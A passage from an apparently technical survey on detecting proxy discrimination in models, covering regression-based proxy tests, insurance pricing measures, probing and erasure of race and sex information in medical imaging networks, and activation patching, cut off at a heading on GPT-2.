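All of these experiments with the search and repair algorithms date from 2017 and used small models. The forest that Datta and colleagues compared with other models had only three trees. All three contained the same test of relationship status, so the search could measure the combined influence of these identical tests. In a larger forest, one tree might test whether a person is under 31 and another whether the person is under 33. The search would treat these as different tests and could miss their joint effect.

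Companies in regulated industries usually take a simpler approach. According to Sharma, writing in November 2026, they typically review a model's inputs with a mix of statistics and human judgement, then remove the ones they consider proxies. Removing inputs can be insufficient, because the retrained tree in the Adult experiment built a new proxy from the remaining columns.

Sharma proposes adjusting a suspect input instead of removing it. An algorithm uses the other inputs to learn a correction that makes the suspect input reveal less about the sensitive attribute. In a test on census data from California, the lowest levels of education were a proxy for the race category "some other race". Sharma measured how well a model could rank people with high incomes above people with low incomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing education lowered the score from 0.896 to 0.887.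 With one type of correction, at the three strongest settings, the adjusted input kept 51 to 89 percent of the benefit of including education.

This method works with larger models because it changes only the inputs. One of Sharma's demonstrations used a classifier with 100 trees, which would be far too many for the 2017 search. But testing single inputs cannot show whether the model combines the adjusted input with others to form a new proxy.

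## Finding proxies in linear regression

The 2017 search is too slow for models that add up many terms. Linear regression, the simplest of these models, multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds the results to predict a quantity such as a crime rate. In 2018, Yeom and colleagues adapted the definition of proxy use to linear regression and found a way to search all combinations of terms at once.

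### Components and their association

A linear regression has the form

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

where the Xs are the inputs and the βs are the coefficients. Yeom and colleagues define a component as any sum of the model's terms in which each term is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

A factor of 1 includes the whole term, 0 leaves it out, and 0.5 includes half of it. Fractions matter because one term plus half of another can be a stronger proxy than any group of whole terms. Because factors must be between 0 and 1, an auditor can't subtract a term that the model adds or count it more than once.

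The association of a component with the protected attribute Z is their squared correlation:

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

The squared correlation is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfect. Its values are not comparable with the entropy-based scores. A yes-or-no guess of group membership that is right for 70 percent of each of two equally sized groups scores 0.16 here, but only 0.06 on the entropy measure. Yeom and colleagues advise against a threshold much above 0.05, which already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

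The measure of association ignores non-linear relationships because a linear model doesn't use them, but a decision based on the model's prediction may. Suppose a component gave members of one group very high or very low values, with the same average as everyone else's. Its association with group membership would be 0, but a police force that acted only on the highest scores could still target that group.

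### Why influence becomes variance

Because a linear regression outputs a number, Yeom and colleagues measure the average squared change in the output instead of counting how often it changes. This simplifies to a variance:

1. Take a person with prediction Ŷ and replace the component's value P with a random donor's value P′. The new prediction is Ŷ − P + P′.
2. The prediction has changed by P′ − P. The donor comes from the same population, so the average change is 0, and the average squared change is the variance of P′ − P.
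3. The two people are drawn independently, so this variance is Var(P′) + Var(P), or 2Var(P).

Dropping the factor of 2 and dividing by the variance of the whole model gives

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

The whole model therefore has an influence of 1.

Yeom and colleagues also show that variance is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that meets three requirements:

- Influence is never negative.
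- It is 0 only for a component that has the same value for everyone.
- If two components are uncorrelated, the influence of their sum is the sum of their influences.

The last requirement can't apply to correlated components, because P and −P each have some influence but sum to zero. The requirement rules out the standard deviation as a measure of influence, for example. If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 3 and 4, their sum has a standard deviation of 5, not 7, whereas the variances add up (9 + 16 = 25).

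The proof first shows that the average of the influences of P and −P is proportional to the variance of P. It then rules out any difference between the two influences. Halving P would halve such a difference but quarter the average, so after enough halvings either P or −P would have a negative influence.

### A proxy made from half a term

Each variable can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation, so uncorrelated variables are perpendicular. A component's association with Z is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Components that pass the association threshold lie inside a double cone around Z, with one half for positive correlations and the other for negative ones. Components that pass the influence threshold are longer than a certain length. The cone extends 45 degrees from Z when ε = 0.5 and 77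 degrees when ε = 0.05, so the lower threshold includes many components that point mostly in other directions.

For example, suppose a lender's score is the sum of an income term and a neighbourhood term. Let Z be 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the others, and let N be an unrelated quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. The income term is Z + 3N. The neighbourhoods are completely segregated, so the neighbourhood term is Z. The auditor sets ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2.

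| Component | Value | Variance | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income term | Z + 3N | 10 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Neighbourhood term | Z | 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Whole score | 2Z + 3N | 13 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Half the income term plus the neighbourhood term | 1.5Z + 1.5N | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Only the mixture passes both thresholds. The income term is too weakly associated with Z, and the neighbourhood term has too little influence. Adding half of the income term gives the neighbourhood term enough influence without weakening its association with Z too much.

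It is reasonable to consider half of the income term even though the lender's program never calculates it. A programmer could split any term into two halves without changing the score, so it would be arbitrary to count only whole terms.

### Two optimisation problems

Instead of listing components, an auditor can ask a computer to find the most influential component that passes the association threshold. The computer chooses the factors α₁ to αₙ, each between 0 and 1, to make Var(P) as large as possible, subject to

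SD(P) ≤ s × Cov(P, Z) / (√ε × SD(Z))

where SD is the standard deviation. Setting s to 1 searches the half of the cone with positive correlations, and setting it to −1 searches the other half. Yeom and colleagues prove that the model has proxy use if and only if at least one of the two solutions has an influence of δ or more. In the lender's case, the solution is the mixture in the table.

This exact problem is hard to solve reliably because it is not convex. Variance can have several peaks within the permitted region, so a solver that keeps moving uphill may stop at one that isn't the highest.

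Yeom and colleagues therefore offer an approximate version that keeps the constraints but maximises a simpler quantity, the sum of the standard deviations of the scaled terms. This is a second-order cone program, which computers can solve efficiently. The component's standard deviation can't exceed this sum, and is smaller when the terms partly cancel. So if even the largest possible sum is too small to reach the influence threshold, the model has no proxy use.

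The approximate version can rule out proxies in a model, but it can't prove that one exists. In the lender's case, the sum is 0.5 × √10 + 1 = 2.58, which gives an influence of 2.58²/13 = 0.51. The true maximum is 0.35. With δ = 0.6, the approximation would correctly find no proxy, but with δ = 0.4, it would raise a false alarm. An auditor can check whether the component it returns is a proxy by calculating that component's actual association and influence, but if it isn't, another component might still be.

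### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Yeom and colleagues first tried the method on the Strategic Subject List, a model the Chicago Police Department used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The model had eight inputs, including age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Its creator said it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination.

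The public dataset contains 398,684 people. Yeom and colleagues kept the 290,085 who were recorded as black or white and as male or female and had no missing data. They didn't have the model itself, so they trained a linear regression to imitate its scores from the same inputs. The imitation explained about 80 percent of the variance in the scores. These are the results for race:

| Association threshold (ε) | Influence found by the exact version | Influence of the approximate version's component | Approximate version's overestimate |
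|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8816 | 0.8476 | 1.6933 |
| 0.02 | 0.2263 | 0.1874 | 0.6683 |
| 0.03 | 0.1090 | 0.0987 | 0.3820 |
| 0.04 | 0.0427 | 0.0420 | 0.1432 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.0080 | 0.0270 |

In the last two rows, the exact solver stopped early because of a numerical problem. At ε = 0.05, the approximate version found a slightly more influential component, so 0.0065 is not the true maximum. The overestimates were usually three to four times the real influence, so false alarms can occur over a wide range of δ. At ε = 0.02, for example, the approximation would wrongly flag the model for any δ between about 0.23 and 0.67.

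Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model contains only weak proxies for race, and weaker ones for gender. If the whole imitation's association with race had been at least 0.01, it would have appeared in the first row with an influence of 1. Its scores must therefore have been almost unrelated to race, provided the solver found the true maximum. But a small change in the threshold can change the verdict. With δ = 0.05, the imitation passes at ε = 0.04 and fails at ε = 0.03. The result also provides little information about the fifth of the variance that the imitation couldn't explain, which is where any non-linear use of a proxy would be.

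### Exempting a justified input

An input can be associated with race and still be a legitimate thing to consider, as the law recognises when it accepts business necessity as a justification. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one such input. A proxy is then excused if it meets two conditions:

- It is no longer a proxy once the exempt input is removed from it.
- Its association with the protected attribute does not exceed that of the exempt input by more than a small tolerance.

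The second condition is needed because adding an input that seems harmless on its own can make an exempt input a stronger proxy. Suppose X₁ is exempt and X₂ is unrelated to Z, but X₁ + X₂ equals Z. Removing X₁ leaves only X₂, which is not a proxy, so the first condition alone would exempt X₁ + X₂ even though it is a perfect proxy.

Handling an exempt input requires only small changes to the search. The auditor fixes the exempt input's factor at 0 to find proxies that remain without it, or raises the association threshold to find proxies that are too much stronger than the exempt input. The auditor can still solve both versions efficiently.

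In the Chicago data, gang membership was more closely associated with race and gender than any other input, and it is a plausible cause of involvement in shootings. When gang membership was exempted, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, which means much of the proxy use came from that input. The exemption assumes that the records are accurate. If the police recorded gang membership less accurately for black people than for white people, the exemption would also cover those errors.

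*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a similar category, the "resolving variable", which the protected attribute affects in a way the auditor accepts. In Berkeley's admissions, for example, the choice of department could be a resolving variable. This approach requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other variables, whereas Yeom and colleagues treat any association as suspect, whatever its cause.

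Exempting several inputs is harder. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, divide the inputs into critical ones, such as a coding test for software engineers, and general ones, such as reference letters. They measure the disparity that the critical inputs can't account for. If a critical and a general input reveal the protected attribute only in combination, Dutta and colleagues count the resulting disparity as not exempt, much as Yeom and colleagues do for X₁ + X₂. Their full measure requires a causal model, and they prove that no measure based only on observed data can meet all their requirements.

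### Crime rates in 1,994 communities

For the second study, Yeom and colleagues built a deliberately naive model to predict rates of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. They used socioeconomic data from the 1990 census and crime data from 1995. They removed inputs that measured race directly or had missing values, which left 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the percentage of a community's residents who were black minus the percentage who were white.

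This model contained much stronger proxies than the Chicago one. One component, made from 58 of the 90 inputs, had an association with race of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single input had an association above 0.73, so a reviewer who checked inputs one at a time would have underestimated how closely the model tracked race. The optimisation took less than a second, although 90 terms can form more than 10²⁷ groups.

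The violent crime rate had an association of 0.48 with the protected attribute, while the model's predictions had an association of 0.65. Yeom and colleagues describe this as the model amplifying the bias in the data. But some increase is expected, because predictions leave out the variation that the inputs can't explain, and removing noise strengthens a correlation. If the model explained 74 percent of the variance in crime rates and its errors were unrelated to race, removing the noise would by itself raise the association from 0.48 to 0.65.

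Exempting any one input made little difference, because closely related inputs formed proxies nearly as strong. Yeom and colleagues also looked briefly at the inputs involved and doubted that using them could be justified.

### Proxies that other terms cancel

The crime model also contained a component with an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. Its variance was 14.5 times that of the whole model, which is possible only if the other terms cancel most of it. This requires a correlation of −0.96 or stronger between the component and the rest of the model.

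Large terms that cancel are common when a regression has many overlapping inputs, and they can be harmless. Suppose a model predicts something from a person's pay rise, which it calculates as this year's pay minus last year's. Last year's pay has a variance of 4 and an association of 0.25 with race. The pay rise has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to both race and last year's pay. This year's pay then has a variance of 5, an association of 0.20 with race and an influence of 5, so it counts as a strong proxy. But the prediction depends only on the pay rise, so the same model with the pay rise as its single input would have no proxy use.

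Sometimes the purpose of a term is to cancel a proxy's effect. In a linear example by Kilbertus and colleagues, a proxy P adds βP to another input X. They remove this effect by basing the prediction on X − βP. The test would still treat the term −βP as a proxy.

Dutta and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a hiring model. An interview score equals ability plus Z, and the model subtracts Z to recover ability. They judge the model fair, reasoning that no proxy influences the output any longer. But the subtracted term would be a perfect proxy under the definition for linear regression. Anupam Datta co-wrote both papers.

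Cancellation doesn't always excuse the use of a proxy. In the masked tree, the effects cancel only between people, and each customer's advertisement still depends on whether the tree detects a pregnancy. In the hiring model, they cancel within each person's score, so nobody's result depends on Z. Dutta and colleagues treat the two kinds of case differently, which seems right, but an auditor has to know how Z affects the other inputs to tell them apart. A proxy's effects in a linear model can also cancel for most people but not for everyone. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, large opposing coefficients have little effect on a typical person's prediction but can greatly change the prediction for someone whose inputs diverge.

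Tschantz distinguishes between a model using a proxy and that proxy being "consequential", which requires the use to cause a difference in outcomes between groups. On this view, a cancelled proxy is used but may not be consequential. An auditor who finds one could rewrite the opposing terms as a single difference and test that instead. In the crime model, how we treat cancelled proxies hardly affects the verdict, because the whole model is also a component, with an association of 0.65 and an influence of 1.

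### Later measures from insurance

Insurance researchers have since developed measures that work for many kinds of pricing model, not only linear ones. They define a proxy more narrowly, as an input that gets credit for the protected attribute's effect on costs. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, give a simple example. The protected attribute D is 0 or 1, and an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that D is 1 equals X. The expected cost of a policy is

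0.5 + X + D

An insurer that leaves out D will find that the best price is 0.5 + 2X. Half of the slope reflects the effect of X on costs, and the other half arises because X predicts D. Several methods detect this:

- Lindholm and colleagues find the closest price that doesn't rely on inferring D, and measure how much of the price's variance remains unexplained. Here the answer is a quarter. They can also divide the total among inputs or groups of inputs, using Shapley values if the shares have to add up.
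- Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, split the effect of each input into a direct part and a proxy part. Here each part equals 1. In two real insurance datasets, they found weak but detectable proxy effects for gender.
- Regulators can compare the coefficient of X with and without D in the model. Here it falls from 2 to 1 when D is added. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) traces this approach to a 2023 draft regulation in Colorado and to a 2007 study of credit-based insurance scores by the US Federal Trade Commission.

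Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, express the effect in money. For each policyholder, they subtract the price that controls for the sensitive attribute from the price that only omits it. They applied this to about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec, using 16 inputs and treating credit score as the sensitive attribute. If the law required insurers only to omit credit scores, most policyholders might pay slightly less than the controlled price, but a minority could be overcharged by 15 to 30 percent.

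These measures can disagree with the test for linear regression. In the example above, the prices 0.5 + 2X and 1 + X each have an association of 1/3 with D and an influence of 1 as a whole model, so the test by Yeom and colleagues gives them the same scores. The insurance measures flag only 0.5 + 2X, because the slope of 1 + X reflects only what X itself adds to costs. They would also not flag an input, however closely it tracked race, if race made no difference to expected costs once the other inputs were known. The test by Yeom and colleagues would flag such an input, and someone would then have to decide whether to exempt it.

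## Information a network holds but may not use

A linear regression has few terms, so an auditor can search every component of it. A neural network has far too many possible steps for that, so researchers usually start with an attribute, such as race, and look for it in the network's activations. They often find it, even in networks not trained to recognise it. Finding it establishes at most the association half of the test for proxy use.

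### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that reads an attribute from a network's activations. An auditor builds one in three steps:

1. Run the network on many people and record the activations in one layer.
2. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from those activations, while keeping the network itself frozen.
3. Measure how well the classifier does on new people.

Medical researchers usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

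*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into activations, and a predictor, which turns the activations into a diagnosis. Under its definition, a network encodes group membership if someone can infer the group from the activations with better than chance accuracy. A probe tests for this using only the activations, so its accuracy doesn't show what the predictor does with them.

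Suppose a layer has two units with activations D + S and D − S, where D measures signs of disease and S is 1 for women and −1 for men. The network bases its diagnosis on the sum of the units, 2D, in which S cancels out. A probe that subtracts the second unit from the first gets 2S and identifies every patient's sex. But overwriting this difference while holding the sum fixed would never change the diagnosis, so the difference has an influence of 0.

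A probe on a whole layer measures only how well the activations predict the attribute, and the attribute doesn't predict all the activations in return. The probe's score is a better candidate for a proxy than the whole layer because it is a single quantity that tracks the attribute. For a linear probe, this score corresponds to a direction in the layer.

### Probes that do too much of the work

A large probe can learn to infer an attribute that the network itself has barely extracted. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this with a control task, in which the same probe has to predict random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

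*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its method scored 74.5 percent on a control task that assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that activations that identify a word also identify any label always assigned to that word.

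Control tasks also suit words better than patients, because words from the training data recur in the test data. If an auditor gave each patient a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new patients. A more useful baseline for patients is the same probe run on a network that was not trained on the medical task.

### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks that could (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The networks predicted self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious correlates did not explain this, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The networks still worked on images so heavily filtered that radiologists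 were not sure they were X-rays.

These results show that the images contain information about race, but the researchers had trained the networks to find it. A preprint of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also reports on a network trained only to detect disease. The researchers removed its final layer, froze the rest and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

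Banerjee and colleagues concluded that such networks are likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The published version says that models "appear to make use of this capability", citing earlier reports that diagnostic accuracy differs between racial groups. Neither version reports an intervention on a network, and accuracy can differ between groups for other reasons. Researchers still infer that a network uses information because it holds that information. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart scans, found information about race in a network's activations and called this a likely cause of the network's uneven performance.

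A probe for race may also detect other characteristics. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at several institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well, apparently because they relied on other characteristics that differed between the groups. This helps explain what the network has learned, but it doesn't rule out a proxy, because a quantity associated with race is a proxy whatever the reason for the association.

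### A network that had never seen an X-ray

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the frozen-network test and added the missing baselines. They probed four networks for race using CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays:

| Frozen network | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
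| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did almost as well on the network trained on photographs, without any medical images, as on the disease networks. Even a network with random weights preserved much of the information. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that training for diagnosis taught a network to recognise race.

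Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity but unknown specificity. It is positive for every network that uses race, and perhaps for many that don't. The sensitivity is perfect only if the probe can extract all the information about race that the rest of the network can. A linear probe could miss information that later non-linear layers use.

In the disease network, the direction in which the activations varied most separated sick patients from healthy ones but showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. Another network, trained to predict disease, race and sex together, was no better at detecting disease, which suggests that race and sex added little useful information.

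After Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease rates, the disease network still caught 72 percent of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients, compared with 78 percent in White patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links. They compared associations and did not change anything inside a fixed network.

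### Comparing thousands of networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and other settings. They measured how well a probe could read age, race or sex from each network, and how much the network's error rates differed between groups. Among networks trained in the standard way, these two measures were correlated. The correlation for age was 0.82 in networks that classify X-rays as clear or not. When a probe could read age more easily, there tended to be a larger gap between old and young patients in how often the network labelled sick patients healthy. The other reported correlations range from 0.59 to 0.81.

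Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a network can encode an attribute without using it. The correlation between the encoding and the gap is suggestive, but some difference in training could have increased both.

They also trained networks with methods that discourage shortcuts, including some that remove demographic information from the activations. This often narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy on data from the same source. But changing the training produces a different network, so the results can't show what the original network used. The probes were still useful for choosing between networks. On data from other hospitals, the networks from which probes could read the least demographic information tended to have smaller gaps than those that were fairest on the original data.

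### Amnesic probing

A more direct approach is to remove the information that a probe can read and see whether the network behaves differently. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with a method called iterative nullspace projection. Let h be the list of activations and w the weights of a linear probe. The new activations are

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The probe's weighted sum is now w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0 for everyone, so it can't distinguish between people. With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives h′ = (1, −1), the same edit as overwriting the sum of two units with 0 while keeping their difference fixed.

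Another probe may still find the attribute in a different direction. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the cleaned activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network, unchanged, on the resulting activations.

Removing anything from the activations might hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the attribute does, there is no evidence that the network used the attribute. In a second control, they supply the correct labels for the removed attribute and retrain the final layer. If performance doesn't recover, removing the attribute must have removed other information as well.

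BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, was tested on six properties of words, including grammatical ones. Its word predictions were 94 percent accurate before any information was removed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
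| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did no harm. Part of speech clearly mattered, because removing information about it did much more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

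In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the task is harder.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was uncorrelated with the effect of removing a property. This broader claim is weaker because it rests on six properties and on raw accuracy. The rank correlation is close to 0, but it rises to 0.77 if we first subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from the probe's accuracy. The phrase boundaries still show that a probe can easily detect a property whose removal has almost no effect.

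An auditor who adapts the method should count changed decisions as well as measure accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change, if new errors replace old ones. Removal gives everyone the same value in the removed directions, whereas the donor method of measuring influence gives each person someone else's value.

### Later erasure methods

Iterative projection can remove more than necessary. For example, it removed 36 directions to erase a yes-or-no property, whether a word starts a phrase. A newer method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the smallest change to the activations that makes their covariance with the attribute zero. For a yes-or-no attribute, this means giving both groups the same average activations, which requires removing only one direction. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) explains that LEACE needs a single calculation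 and that it guarantees no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used to fit it. The guarantee doesn't cover non-linear classifiers or new data.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar linear erasure to six existing image networks, four trained on everyday images and two on biomedical ones. Using 230,697 chest X-rays, they removed one patient attribute at a time from the activations, retrained a linear classifier to detect each of ten findings, such as pneumonia, and measured how much its AUC fell.

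| Attribute removed | Probe AUC before removal | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to decode from the network than sex or race, but it mattered much more. The best predictor of the size of the fall was how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding among the patients.

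Removing race also did little to make the classifiers perform more equally across four racial groups. The average gap between the highest and lowest group AUC fell only from 0.071 to 0.070, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from linear use of race. However, a non-linear probe could still predict race from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.91, so a non-linear classifier might still use it.

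Kim and colleagues erased information about race from the activations, but then trained a new classifier, and they describe their measure as associational. A small fall in accuracy shows that a classifier can predict nearly as well without this information, but the original classifier may still have used it. For example, the original might use race to estimate the risk of kidney disease even though the activations also contain direct signs of the disease. After the erasure, a new classifier could use those signs instead and be just as accurate. Amnesic probing avoids this problem by leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

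A large fall can also mislead, because the same features of an image may indicate both age and disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examines this in six medical image networks. Erasing age and sex made disease detection worse in every setting. The researchers then paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and similar age, so that age and sex could no longer help predict who was sick. If the erasure had removed real signs of disease, it would still have made detection worse among these pairs. The erasure made no detectable difference, so the original losses came from using age and sex as shortcuts. If the researchers had matched on age alone, the remaining effect of sex would have looked like a loss of real signs of disease.

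### Race in stored language-model vectors

Researchers also use probes on language models, often to find out what the activations could reveal to someone else. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B summarising hospital records. A system like this may store some activations as a compact vector for later search or monitoring, and people who can't see the original records may have access to the vector.

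The researchers used a linear probe to try to predict patients' recorded race from two such vectors. One contained the activations for the last token (a word or part of a word) before the model began its summary, and the other was an average over all the tokens in the prompt. The test data had equal numbers from five racial categories, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The probe was right about 23 percent of the time with the last token and 32 percent with the average. Training the model to hide race in the last token reduced the probe's accuracy on that token to 20.3 percent, but its accuracy on the average stayed at about 32 percent.

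Liu and colleagues were studying privacy, so they did not test whether race affected the model's summaries. A separate classifier correctly predicted a patient's race from those summaries 30 percent of the time, but it did equally well when trained and tested on human-written summaries. The association between race and the model's summaries may therefore come from the medical facts they report. To test whether the model uses race information, an auditor would have to change that information inside the model and see whether the summary changed.

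Of the two vectors, only the last token's activations could contain a witness in such a test, because the model uses them to choose the first word of its summary. The model never uses the average, which is computed only for storage. Overwriting the average therefore could not change the summary, even though race is easier to read from it than from the last token's activations.

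## Changing a network's activations to test for use

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about race or sex. To find out whether the network uses that information, an auditor has to change it in the activations, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes. This is the influence half of the test, applied to activations instead of questions in a decision tree. Different ways of changing an activation can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

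### Cutting a network in two

Suppose an auditor cuts a network after one of its layers. The layers before the cut, f, turn an input x into a list of activations, h = f(x). The layers after the cut, g, turn those activations into the output, g(h). The auditor then picks a part of h, such as one unit or one direction, and calls its value u. In a language model, the auditor also picks a token, because each token has its own activations. Replacing u with a new value v, while keeping the rest of h fixed, changes the output by

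effect = g(h with u replaced by v) − g(h)

If the output is a decision, the auditor instead counts how often it changes.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, made this kind of cut in a network that recognises objects in photographs. Three of them, Sen, Datta and Fredrikson, had helped develop the test for decision trees. The full network recognised only 14 percent of chainsaws. This rose to 71 percent when the researchers kept only the units in one layer that most influenced its recognition of chainsaws, and to 21 percent when they kept the most active units instead. A unit can therefore be highly active without having much influence on the output.

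Leino and colleagues measured influence by the average gradient, which is how quickly the output rises, on average, as a unit's activation increases slightly. This measure can miss a masked proxy. In a network version of the masked tree, let u be 1 for pregnant customers and −1 for others, and let e be 1 for high engagement and −1 for low. The network shows the baby advertisement if u × e is positive. Increasing u raises this product for half the customers and lowers it for the other half, so the average gradient is 0. Counting changed advertisements instead gives an influence of 0.5, as for the tree.

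### Choosing the new value

Suppose a network scores loan applications, and one of its units has an activation of 6 for a particular application. If the auditor changes only the applicant's first name, from a typically male name to a typically female one, the activation is 2. The auditor could replace the 6 with any of these values:

| Replacement | New value | Question | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
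| Zero | 0 | What if the unit were switched off? | −2 |
| The average over all applicants | 4.4 | What if the unit could not tell applicants apart? | 0.2 |
| A random applicant's value | 5 | How much do decisions depend on this unit in the population? | 0.5 |
| The value from the matched application | 2 | How much of the name's effect passes through this unit? | −1 |
| The original value plus a steering vector | 6 − 8 = −2 | Can this unit change the output if pushed far enough? | −3 |

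Researchers call the first two replacements ablation and the next two activation patching. The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. If m is the midpoint between the original and matched values, then

dose = (v − m) / (u − m)

The original value has a dose of 1, the matched value −1 and the midpoint 0. In this example, switching the unit off changes it more than giving it the matched value does. If the matched value were 5 instead of 2, setting the unit to zero would have a dose of −11. Ahmad and colleagues point out that experimenters who use zero or the average don't control the dose, because it depends on each pair of inputs.

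The random applicant's value corresponds to the measure used for trees:

influence = Pr[ g(h(X) with u(X) replaced by u(X′)) ≠ g(h(X)) ]

where X′ is the donor. The calculation of u takes the place of p1, and g, with the rest of h as its other inputs, takes the place of p2.

A random donor differs from the applicant in many ways, so if a unit responds to both income and sex, this measure combines their effects. The matched value isolates the effect of the name. But the network might also infer sex from the applicant's occupation, and an auditor who changes only names would not detect that.

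### Total, direct and indirect effects

The matched replacement comes from mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator. In a network, the cause is a change to the input and the mediator is the part being tested.

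Let x be the original application and x′ the one with the new name. Let y(x, u) be the output for input x when the part has the value u. Then

total effect = y(x′, u(x′)) − y(x, u(x))

direct effect = y(x′, u(x)) − y(x, u(x))

indirect effect = y(x, u(x′)) − y(x, u(x))

The direct effect is the change in the network's output when the input contains the new name but the part keeps the value it had with the old name. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input contains the old name but the part is set to the value it would have with the new name.

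Suppose the new name raises u and another activation, b, from 0 to 1, and the network's score is 50 + 10u + 10b + 20ub.

| | Original b | New b |
|---|---|---|
| Original u | 50 | 60 |
| New u | 60 | 90 |

The total effect is 40 points, but the direct and indirect effects are 10 each. The remaining 20 points appear only when both activations change. Without the last term of the formula, the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

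### Gender in GPT-2

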